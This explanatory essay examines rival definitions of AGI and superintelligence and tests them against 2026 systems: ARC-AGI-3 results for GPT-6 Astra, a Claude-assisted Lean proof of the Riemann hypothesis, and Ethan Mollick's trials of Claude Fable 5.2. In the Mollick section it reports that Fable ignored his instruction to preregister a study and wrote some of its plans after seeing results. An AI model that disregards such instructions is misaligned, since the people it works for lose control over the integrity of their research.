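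The measure has serious practical problems. No program can compute K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes it difficult to build a usable test. K also depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, so changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, though it supports the attempt to judge intelligence by decisions across many environments.

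The weighting heavily favours simple tasks. If running a hospital takes 1,000 more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, it counts 2^1,000 times less, so it has practically no effect on the score. Legg and Hutter concede that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score very well against some learning algorithms. Chollet thinks this approach is mistaken, because we can only measure intelligence relative to some set of tasks, and the only set we can assess meaningfully is the tasks that matter to people. His choice is better for deciding whether a machine is AGI, since the definition of AGI already compares the machine with people.

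### Which part of the machine is the learner

Legg and Hutter also describe an ideal agent, AIXI, that would get the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in, revises their probabilities as it observes more, and chooses the actions with the best expected results. Because AIXI is a learning procedure that starts with no data, Genewein and colleagues compare it with a model's architecture and training algorithm together. They add that a trained model is comparable with AIXI only if AIXI has had the same training data. Even then, the model might do better on a particular set of benchmarks because it is more specialised, although AIXI would eventually overtake it as the tasks became more varied.

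Comparisons with people need the same care. An educated adult corresponds to a trained model, and a newborn to an untrained architecture. Comparing a model's entire training with the afternoon an adult spends learning a new game is misleading, because the adult already had twenty or more years of preparation.

### A human is not a finished mind

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the term AGI has encouraged people to aim at the wrong thing. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that the term arose as a reaction to narrow AI, and that the success of pretraining, which makes a model better at almost everything at once, then led people to imagine a finished mind that could do every job on the day of its release. By that standard, he argued, a human is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of basic skills but lack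 an enormous amount of knowledge and depend on continual learning. He compared the superintelligence he has in mind to a brilliant and eager fifteen-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

This is another argument against definitions of AGI that require mastery of every field. It is much weaker against definitions that require matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, since the median human meets that standard by definition.

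He complains that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", a line the Dwarkesh Podcast uses to introduce the episode. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for ten thousand hours and one who does nearly as well after a hundred. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks today's models resemble the first. According to The Decoder (2025), he clarified three days later that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing.

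Sutskever expects models that learn like humans in five to twenty years. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that he gives no evidence for this forecast and doesn't explain how anyone would build such models. That is a reason to give the forecast little weight, but his diagnosis doesn't depend on it and can be tested on existing models.

### Learning on the job

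Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, had made a related argument a few months earlier in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025), which calls the lack of continual learning a huge bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to build small language-model tools for producing his podcast. The models did the tasks passably, but he couldn't train them as he would a new employee, who remembers which edits the boss disliked and works out why. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions were. Patel infers that big companies have been slow to hand work to AI mainly because the models lack continual learning, not because managers are stodgy.

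In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less pessimistic. He says that once he has figured out how to get an AI to do something, it's done. A person does the learning and the AI uses what they learned, which works well when someone can write the lesson down. Nobody can fully write down how to play the saxophone, which is Patel's example.

By December 2025, AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models rehearse skills such as using a web browser or building a spreadsheet. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) sharpens Patel's earlier argument by arguing that if models will soon learn on the job, this rehearsal is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.

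A third possibility is that companies could train a model in advance on enough ordinary work for it to match the median person on most cognitive tasks without learning anything on the job. That would be AGI by the capability standard, so Patel's conclusion partly depends on his definition. His argument is stronger for particular workplaces, because no developer can train a model in advance on a firm's history with its clients.

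Patel expects progress on continual learning to be gradual. In a passage quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares it with in-context learning, which became prominent with GPT-3 in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expects companies to release something they call continual learning fairly soon, but thinks human-level continual learning may take another five to ten years.

### Adaptation as the definition

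Wang defines intelligence as the kind of adaptation he wanted the field to study. The system must work with limited memory and processing power, respond in real time, and accept tasks its designers never foresaw. A program that sorts lists perfectly has no intelligence in this sense, because it never changes. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, has none either, because it needs unlimited computing power.

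Bach wants a learner to be compact and to need little data. Chollet doesn't require compactness, so a system can store a whole library and score almost as well on his measure, as long as the library is irrelevant to the task.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including machine learning pioneer Yann LeCun, propose abandoning AGI as a goal. They argue that human intelligence isn't general, because evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and that we fail to notice how much lies outside that range. For example, Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with a computer.

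Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this view confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is mostly about the word "general". Neither side doubts that people can learn a wide range of useful jobs, or that no one can learn to beat the best chess engines unaided.

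Goldfeder and colleagues instead propose the goal of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They say this makes SAI easier to assess than a goal defined by what a system can already do, because the list of possible tasks is endless. But testing learning speed also requires choosing tasks, and they leave open which tasks count as useful. They also set no limit on how long adaptation may take, so a machine that needed ten years to learn each job might still qualify.

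Speed is different from efficiency in Chollet's sense. A chess program that plays a million games against itself overnight learns very fast but uses a huge amount of experience. Goldfeder and colleagues approve of such methods because they can surpass human performance without imitating people. Chollet accepts that time, computing power, energy and risk are also worth measuring. The best measure depends on what is scarce. Practice games are easy to generate, but a system learning to treat a rare disease may get only forty patients.

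### What "learning like a human" could mean

The phrase can mean needing as little experience as a person does, accumulating knowledge and skills over years as a person does, or using the same process as the brain. A system can do any of these without the others.

In-context learning can be efficient, at least after pretraining, but what the model learns this way doesn't last. A spam filter retrained every night on millions of messages keeps learning, but it needs far more examples than a person would. An exact simulation of Henry Molaison's brain after his surgery would use a human process but couldn't form lasting memories of events.

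Efficiency affects results wherever examples are scarce or expensive, as with the rare disease. Continual learning affects them wherever new work builds on earlier work, as it does in most jobs. Whether the learning process resembles the brain's makes no direct difference to results. At most the resemblance is useful as evidence, because a machine that learned as people do would need less testing. People who care about what AI will do in the world have good reason to demand efficiency and continual learning, but not a brain-like process.

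Patel's case depends on continual learning, and Sutskever's also depends on efficiency. Chollet's formula covers only efficiency, because for simplicity he assumes the system starts every new task with only its built-in knowledge. He says the formula could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

### Head starts

People often object that comparing a model's training with a human lifetime leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that prepared the human brain. They argue that if pretraining counts against the model, evolution should count against us too. Chollet answers that evolution can pass on very little information. It can encode only features of the world that affected survival and stayed the same for a very long time, and we share most of the resulting knowledge with other primates.

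The numbers partly support him. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, and that has to specify the whole body. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, more than 2,500 times as much. But a small amount of information can be extremely valuable and may have taken a very long search to find. Evolution may have supplied an excellent way of learning. Chollet treats an inherited way of learning as part of intelligence, so he would not subtract it. On that view, evolution explains why people learn well and gives us no reason to doubt that they do.

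Sutskever adds that people learn mathematics and programming reliably, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He takes this as a sign that people are better at learning in general. The evidence is suggestive, but these skills may draw on older abilities, such as language and a sense of space, and teachers have had centuries to adapt how they present mathematics to human minds.

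Starting knowledge is also hard to account for in machines. If we measure from before pretraining, a language model has almost no priors and an immense amount of experience, but if we measure from afterwards, much of that experience becomes prior knowledge. Chollet adds priors and experience together, so pretraining still counts when we move the starting point. Starting later can lower the total, however, because priors can never exceed 1, while experience has no upper limit, since information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again each time it comes up. He concludes that measuring priors fully is impractical and recommends comparing systems that start with similar ones. No person starts with anything like the knowledge of a pretrained model, so the best remaining way to compare them is on tasks that the pretraining didn't cover.

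Learning also slows down as skill increases. Suppose a learner's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of practice time, so halving the error rate takes four times as much practice. If the learner makes errors 20 percent of the time after 100 hours, it reaches 10 percent after 400 hours and 5 percent after 1,600. The same learner looks much slower between 400 and 1,600 hours than between 100 and 400. A model that already programs at an expert level may therefore gain less from a week of feedback than a junior programmer does, without being worse at learning. Chollet addresses this by comparing how much experience each system needs to reach the same fixed level of skill. To compare learning rates, the starting levels have to match too, and models rarely match people at both the starting and final levels.

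### Notes, context and weights

Chollet's definition does not require learning to change a model's weights. He describes a system as having a state and a rule for updating that state after feedback. The state can include a file of notes or the text in a model's context. By this definition, a model that writes itself notes and improves because of them has learned. It would get no credit for this on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory test, which is run with such aids switched off.

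A direct test would be to give a system two hundred jobs from one employer, with the feedback an ordinary employee would get. The testers would check whether it made fewer mistakes on the last jobs than on comparable early ones, and whether it could still do the first kind of job at the end. The system would have to keep its own notes, because otherwise some of the credit would belong to whoever wrote them. If it passed at a reasonable cost, the employer would have no reason to care whether the lessons were stored in weights or in a file. The system might well fail at skills that are hard to put into words.

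### What researchers have measured

The most familiar comparison of sample efficiency is between the amounts of text that a model and a person learn from. Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words. If a person takes in 300 million words before adulthood, the model had about 90,000 times as much. This ratio is a poor measure of the gap in sample efficiency because the two did not reach the same level of skill. Qwen3 learned from text in more than a hundred languages and can answer questions on far more subjects than any person.

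The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, makes a fairer comparison by training models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child has heard by early adolescence. In the 2024 round, the best models were good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones but did only modestly better than chance on a test of everyday knowledge. A machine can apparently learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears. Children may know more about everyday life because they learn more from each sentence or because they have also spent years handling objects and moving around, but the competition doesn't settle which.

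The zeros that GPT-4 and GPT-5 received for long-term memory storage show that neither model kept anything from one session to the next without outside aids. They don't show what would happen if developers updated the weights as the model worked. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues tested part of that question more directly in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). They taught a small model new facts and then checked how well it still answered general-knowledge questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71 percent after a common method that trains only a small set of added weights. With the researchers' own method, which changes only the parts of a memory layer most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11 percent and the model learned the new facts equally well.

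Learning therefore doesn't have to cause as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning does. But an 11 percent loss from one round of lessons would soon add up if each later round caused a similar loss, and remembering facts is easier than gradually getting better at a job, which is what Patel wants.

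## How the systems of 2026 fare under each standard

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all", because people have their own definitions. He expected AI to cross most people's threshold around Astra, perhaps with the model before or after it, and said "we're into the AGI era now". The AGI Society also quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

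Huang was less guarded, posting "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester thinks Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but it also accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, yet he answered Huang with a different standard, ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They had agreed that an AI completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks, such as writing Pulitzer-quality books and making Nobel-quality discoveries, are beyond almost everyone, so Forrester has a point that they suit superintelligence better than AGI. But Marcus and Brundage settled on them in 2024, long before Astra, so Marcus didn't invent them to deny that Astra is AGI.

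Brockman's idea of AGI involves a good deal of learning. When his interviewer suggested that AGI might need a model that learns continuously, he replied that whether memories are stored in the weights or in a file of notes is a detail. He cares whether the system can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, and he said that writing things down had taken models much further than seemed reasonable. He also said that OpenAI's staff had spent much of the year writing instructions to show its models how the company does things, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. He takes this as a sign that Astra generalises better than earlier models. But people wrote those instructions, and a system that kept its own notes for years would have to notice for itself when they were out of date.

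### Learning games without instructions

The most direct public evidence about how Astra learns comes from ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the benchmark's design and gives Astra's results.

The player, human or machine, starts an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions or stated aim. It must try actions to learn what they do, then work out rules that predict what will happen next. It must also infer the aim from occasional signs of success. It then plans a series of moves towards that aim and revises the plan when something unexpected happens. The games assume only the basic knowledge that Chollet's earlier puzzles did, so wide reading should help less than it would on an exam.

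Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, it calculated the median number of actions used by the players who finished. If the median is 40 and a machine takes 80, the machine has needed twice as much experience to finish the level. The score depends on efficiency as well as completion, so a program that finishes by trying every move in every order gets little credit. However, the time a machine spends thinking between moves does not affect its score.

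The baseline is a little harder to match than "the median human" suggests, because it excludes everyone who gave up. ARC Prize also says humans can solve all the games, but that doesn't mean a typical participant solved them all.

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent, according to the revised version of the launch paper. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. In September, Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize reported a score of 99.9 percent on a different harness the same day, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites that figure in announcing that the model had saturated the benchmark.

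### Whether the harness is part of the learner

Both harnesses give the model the information it needs to play. Under the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories so that the model can keep using them. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts:

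| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, the score generally rises with the amount of reasoning, apart from an odd reversal at the lowest levels, while on the adapter it barely changes. Astra does far better when it keeps its past reasoning and does the least new reasoning than when it does the most reasoning but keeps only its notes. Much of its trouble on the standard harness therefore seems to come from losing track of its earlier thinking rather than from being unable to work out the rules.

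The adapter can reasonably be counted as part of the learner. Human players remember what they were thinking a move ago without having to write it down. Chollet's definition also allows a system's state to include more than its weights. According to ARC Prize, the adapter stores and condenses the model's output and adds no knowledge of the games. If OpenAI had instead supplied a list of common game rules, whoever wrote the list would deserve part of the credit for the higher score.

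ARC Prize still has reasons for reporting the lower figure. The standard harness compares companies more fairly because it tests every model under the same conditions. Its notes are also open to inspection, while the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize. Finally, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with visible notes alone. The last reason is the weakest, because an employer would not care which kind of memory a worker used. The 99.9 percent score is more relevant for judging what the product can learn.

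In a third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could also run code, and it wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, modelled the moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Astra deserves credit for building these tools, but the human players couldn't run code and didn't even have a scratch pad, so their results are not a fair baseline for this set-up.

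With the adapter and at the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra's notes show part of its method. It invented a compact shorthand for each game, and a single line might record the turn number, the player's coordinates, the direction the player was facing, and that the player was carrying nothing. These notes are an example of in-context learning that works well on a new problem, but Astra cost much more per game than people did. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9 percent run cost about $18,800.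 The test would need nearly 1,500 games for the cost per game to match, and it has far fewer.

### Why a full score doesn't settle it

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A low score on its benchmark's games is good evidence that a system falls short, because people can learn them. A full score shows only that the system can learn this kind of skill. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that saturating it would not prove AGI. It says Astra's result does not prove AGI either, although it regards the result as a step change in what leading models can do.

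Its main reason is that each game has a fixed format and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Someone learning to manage a restaurant has to deal with staff who react differently on different days, some mistakes that take months to show up, and no obvious definition of success. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age (2026) that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency, a very specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for the whole.

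A score on ARC-AGI-3, like one on Chollet's earlier puzzles, is not adjusted for practice on similar problems before the test. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months could therefore come from better general learning, training on many similar home-made games, or both.

The games also don't test whether learning lasts. Astra retains what it learns during a game, but it doesn't have to remember an employer's preferences for a year or stay good at an old job while learning a new one. On the learning standard, the result is strong evidence of efficient learning within a short task but provides almost no evidence about continual learning. It also counts against the claim that machines always need far more direct experience than people to learn something new.

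### Astra and the older tests

The AGI Society, a research association, assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. It found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI and pointed out that this problem is much older than current models.

The first two tests in the AGI Society's comparison are Turing's Imitation Game, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to produce something its designers cannot explain from how they built it. For both, the Society lists evidence only from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. It says several other dimensions of general intelligence have not been directly evaluated on Astra either. A language model on its own cannot pass some of the proposed tests, such as the Wozniak Coffee Test, which requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee.

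Leaving out tests that need a body is reasonable if AGI concerns cognitive tasks, as it does for Genewein and colleagues. Nilsson's employment test is harder to set aside. It asks whether a machine can do the jobs that people are paid to do, which is close to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI's published scores for Astra bear on that question, but they vary a great deal. The AGI Society's list includes:

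- 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems
- 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the ability to operate a computer
- 59.3 percent on Agents' Last Exam
- 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a command line
- 41.4 percent on AutomationBench

The tests differ in difficulty, so these scores shouldn't be read as a profile of strengths and weaknesses. A score of 41 percent on one test could beat most professionals while 73 percent on another falls short of an ordinary office worker. The list shows that Astra can do a wide range of difficult things, but placing it at a percentile would require human scores on the same tasks.

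The majority rule, with the median person as the comparison, gives a reasonable case for calling Astra AGI, because few people could even attempt most of these tests. The case is much weaker under an every-domain rule, because none of the listed tests checks whether the model remembers something two days later, an ability on which GPT-5 scored zero.

The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's work. A few days after the release, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and check it. Most definitions treat AGI as a property of a single system, so a company could have one model that excels at mathematics and another that excels at programming without having AGI.

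### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November a more striking result came from Anthropic. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns a function that begins as the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and that mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, every other zero has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be: the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x log x. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000.

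In August, Anthropic reported that Claude could not resolve the Riemann hypothesis, though its attempt had led to a new partial result about the zeta function's zeros. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced a proof he had found with an unreleased version of Claude. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he steered Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that involved some mathematics beyond his expertise.

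He released no ordinary paper. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. (Some reports also gave a length of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge said was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.)

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four things:

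1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the proof is that same statement, as two independent comparison tools confirmed.
4. Several separately written proof checkers accept every step.

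The first and third checks matter because a computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes another check, run at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Claude and a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. By then, an error in the logic would require the same undetected fault in several programs written by different people.

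The proof has passed every formal check, but understanding it is taking longer. Rubinstein has used AI models to help write a 265-page guide for human readers, but the version of 22 November still relies on the Lean code for thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, said the announcement had "enormous historic significance" but left the prize undecided. The institute said that its rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. According to Business Standard, they require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians.

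Other results from the same month have been checked less. A physicist worked with Astra to develop a proposed quantum theory of gravity, which VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes as unverified and contested. OpenAI and Anthropic also released competing proofs of a conjecture about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. Lean accepted Anthropic's proof, but only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the conjecture, which is the first check on the list above. Without people to make that check, a verified proof may not establish the result in its title.

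### What the proof shows about the machine

By the capability standard, the Riemann proof is evidence of superhuman ability in at least one field, because mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years. But Claude shares the credit with Alpöge, who chose the problem and the general direction. Nobody has shown that Claude would have succeeded without him or with a less expert partner. His part would matter less if Claude regularly solved problems of this kind with guidance from people who knew little mathematics.

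Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence sets a higher bar even for this single task, because it compares a system with tens of thousands of experts working together. No one has assembled such a group to work on the hypothesis, so we can't infer from the long history of failure what one could have done.

Claude's result is more mixed under the learning standard. No proof existed, so Claude can't have recalled it from its training data and must have gone well beyond what it had seen, which counts in its favour on Chollet's measure. But the measure divides by prior knowledge and experience, and Claude had trained on an enormous amount of mathematics. A mathematician who reads a few thousand papers in a lifetime and finds a somewhat lesser theorem may be the more efficient learner.

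Some mathematicians object to the way the result came about. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes Eugenia Cheng, who compares it to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering. For her, mathematics is the work of reaching a result. Her objection is a good reason to deny that the machine did what mathematicians value in their work, but not that it is intelligent, unless we also think that intelligence requires working as people do.

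### Superintelligence and driving lessons

Musk concluded from the proof that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista (2026) reports that he declared this on X on 22 November and welcomed people to the singularity, a hypothetical period of runaway technological change. He did not name the model he meant or offer specific evidence.

LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". In the post, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, he pointed out that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions (level-5 autonomy), even though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice and the companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do with no prior training.

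One of the two arguments in his post is that machines can't yet do something that ordinary people can. This works against Musk if superintelligence means outperforming people in virtually every domain of human activity, because one proof, however remarkable, can't establish that. It would be less effective against someone who claimed only that AI was superintelligent at mathematics. Anyone who restricts the definition to cognitive tasks could also dismiss the robots, but driving is harder to dismiss because it involves plenty of judgement.

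LeCun's comparison is not quite fair. Level 5 is a demanding standard, and a teenager with 20 hours of practice could easily crash on an icy mountain road at night. Someone who replied to LeCun pointed out that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, and claimed that they drive better than humans. The comparison also involves different systems, since the version of Claude that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis is not the software that drives cars. To test Musk's claim, we would need to know which system he had in mind, and then see whether it could drive or learn to drive.

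LeCun's other argument concerns how much practice the learner needs, and it would still hold if level-5 cars went on sale tomorrow. Cars that had needed billions of hours of data to match a teenager would still be poor learners by Chollet's measure. Another user replied that the teenager "had 17 years of training". That is right to an extent. A teenager arrives at the first lesson already able to see, judge distances and guess what a pedestrian will do next, and has probably spent years watching other people drive. The same applies to LeCun's eight-year-old, who has had eight years of preparation.

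Even so, 17 years is only about 100,000 waking hours. A billion hours of driving data, which is less than LeCun's figure, is ten thousand times as much. The ratio is rough, because LeCun doesn't say how much of the data any company used, and an hour of living isn't the same as an hour of recorded driving. But those 17 years also prepared the teenager to cook, argue and play football, so it would be odd to count all of that time as preparation for driving.

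A fairer test would let both learners draw on their general preparation. Developers would take a model that had trained on a broad range of text, video and physical activity but had never practised driving, and give it 20 hours of lessons in a car with an instructor. If it then drove as well as the teenager, LeCun's comparison would lose most of its force, however much data the earlier training had used. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make this outcome more plausible than it seemed a year earlier, although the games, unlike traffic, wait for the player to move.

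### One user's trials of Claude Fable 5.2

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, tested a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, on longer and messier projects before its public launch. He described them in November in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He took AGI to mean an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on computers. This is stricter than the median-person standard, but it leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most complete jobs. He judged the model to be "almost" AGI, or what he calls Jagged AGI.

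These tests come from one user, Mollick, who chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself, and had no control group of human experts working to the same instructions. They are still useful because he describes what went wrong in enough detail to show where the remaining gaps are.

Some projects went almost perfectly. He asked Fable to turn a small keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model figured out how the lights, knob and joystick worked from the code of the keyboard's two control apps, then wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

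Mollick asked Fable for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sales representatives about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had handed in the plan, but he stopped before the launch, partly because some of the infrastructure it relied on didn't exist yet. The test shows that Fable can plan a business, but not whether it can run one, which would test its ability to learn as circumstances changed.

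Fable's weaknesses were clearer in a project to recreate a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable researched all 35 major works on the syllabus, and Mollick found no major errors when he checked the work, partly with other AI models. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. When the model explained why a poem's rhythm mattered, it gave confident readings that took no account of what Auden himself had said. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but it found none of them on its own.

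Mollick also asked Fable for original academic research. It found that registrations of new companies rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about the same proportion when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records showed no comparable change in business activity, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the research design was clever and the paper better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. The paper ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had told Fable to preregister the study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Instead, Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results were in. No human has fully checked the findings.

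These failures are hard to fit into a definition that counts tasks. It's unclear, for example, whether Fable can write a research paper. It chose a good question, found the data and wrote the code, but it couldn't tell when to stop and it ignored an instruction to preregister, which protects against self-deception. Its average score across those parts would be high, but a journal editor would still reject the paper, because good data analysis doesn't make up for a missing preregistration or a hundred unnecessary pages. The gaps Mollick found are within tasks as well as between them, and a benchmark that marks only the final answer can miss them.

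Fable's strong response to correction matters under the learning standard, but Mollick's account of the Auden course shows it improving only one piece of work under his direction. To test whether Fable had learned his taste, he would have to ask it to build another course a month later without mentioning bells.

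## Why human ability is an unlikely ceiling, and what could hold AI near it

By late 2026, AI systems had surpassed people in some fields and still fell short in others. As their weaker skills catch up, their overall ability could in principle level off near the human level. According to Musser, the early AGI researchers never expected that, because they saw no reason to think human intelligence was the highest possible. That is why Goertzel calls the human level arbitrary.

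The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In outline, and with a few details added, the argument goes:

1. Biology limits human ability. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. People spend decades learning and then die, and they can pass on what they know only as fast as they can speak or write.
2. Machines don't have these limits, or have much looser ones.
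3. Loosening the limits makes a mind more capable.
4. So if people keep improving machines, the machines will pass the human level unless something else stops them there.

The second step is the easiest to support. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, transcribed by Amara, Bostrom said that a neuron fires about 200 times a second, while a transistor switches about a billion times. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 100 metres per second, but in computers they can travel at the speed of light. A computer can also be the size of a warehouse. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, adds that developers can easily edit and copy software.

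These figures compare components, so they don't mean that a computer thinks millions of times faster than a person. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) points out that clock speed alone doesn't determine performance and that the brain does far more in parallel than a processor.

The third step is less certain. Some tasks leave no room to improve on human performance, since a bright child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. *Defining and Exploring the Intelligence Space* (2023) expresses doubt that there is enough room above human intelligence for exponential improvement, or for more than a few generations of machines that each design a better one.

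Chess ability can go well beyond the human level. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), the best program in July 2020 was rated 3558, while the highest rating any human had reached was 2882. Under the standard formula, a player that far behind would win about 2 percent of the points on average, although the two ratings come from separate pools of players and aren't strictly comparable. Groups of people offer better evidence about practical work. A company can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone, so useful ability certainly extends beyond that of any one person.

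*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts that AGI is possible but denies that superintelligence is must believe that machines' general intelligence has an upper limit close to our own. It would be a strange coincidence for the limit to fall there if it came from physics or the price of chips, but less strange if machines got their abilities from us.

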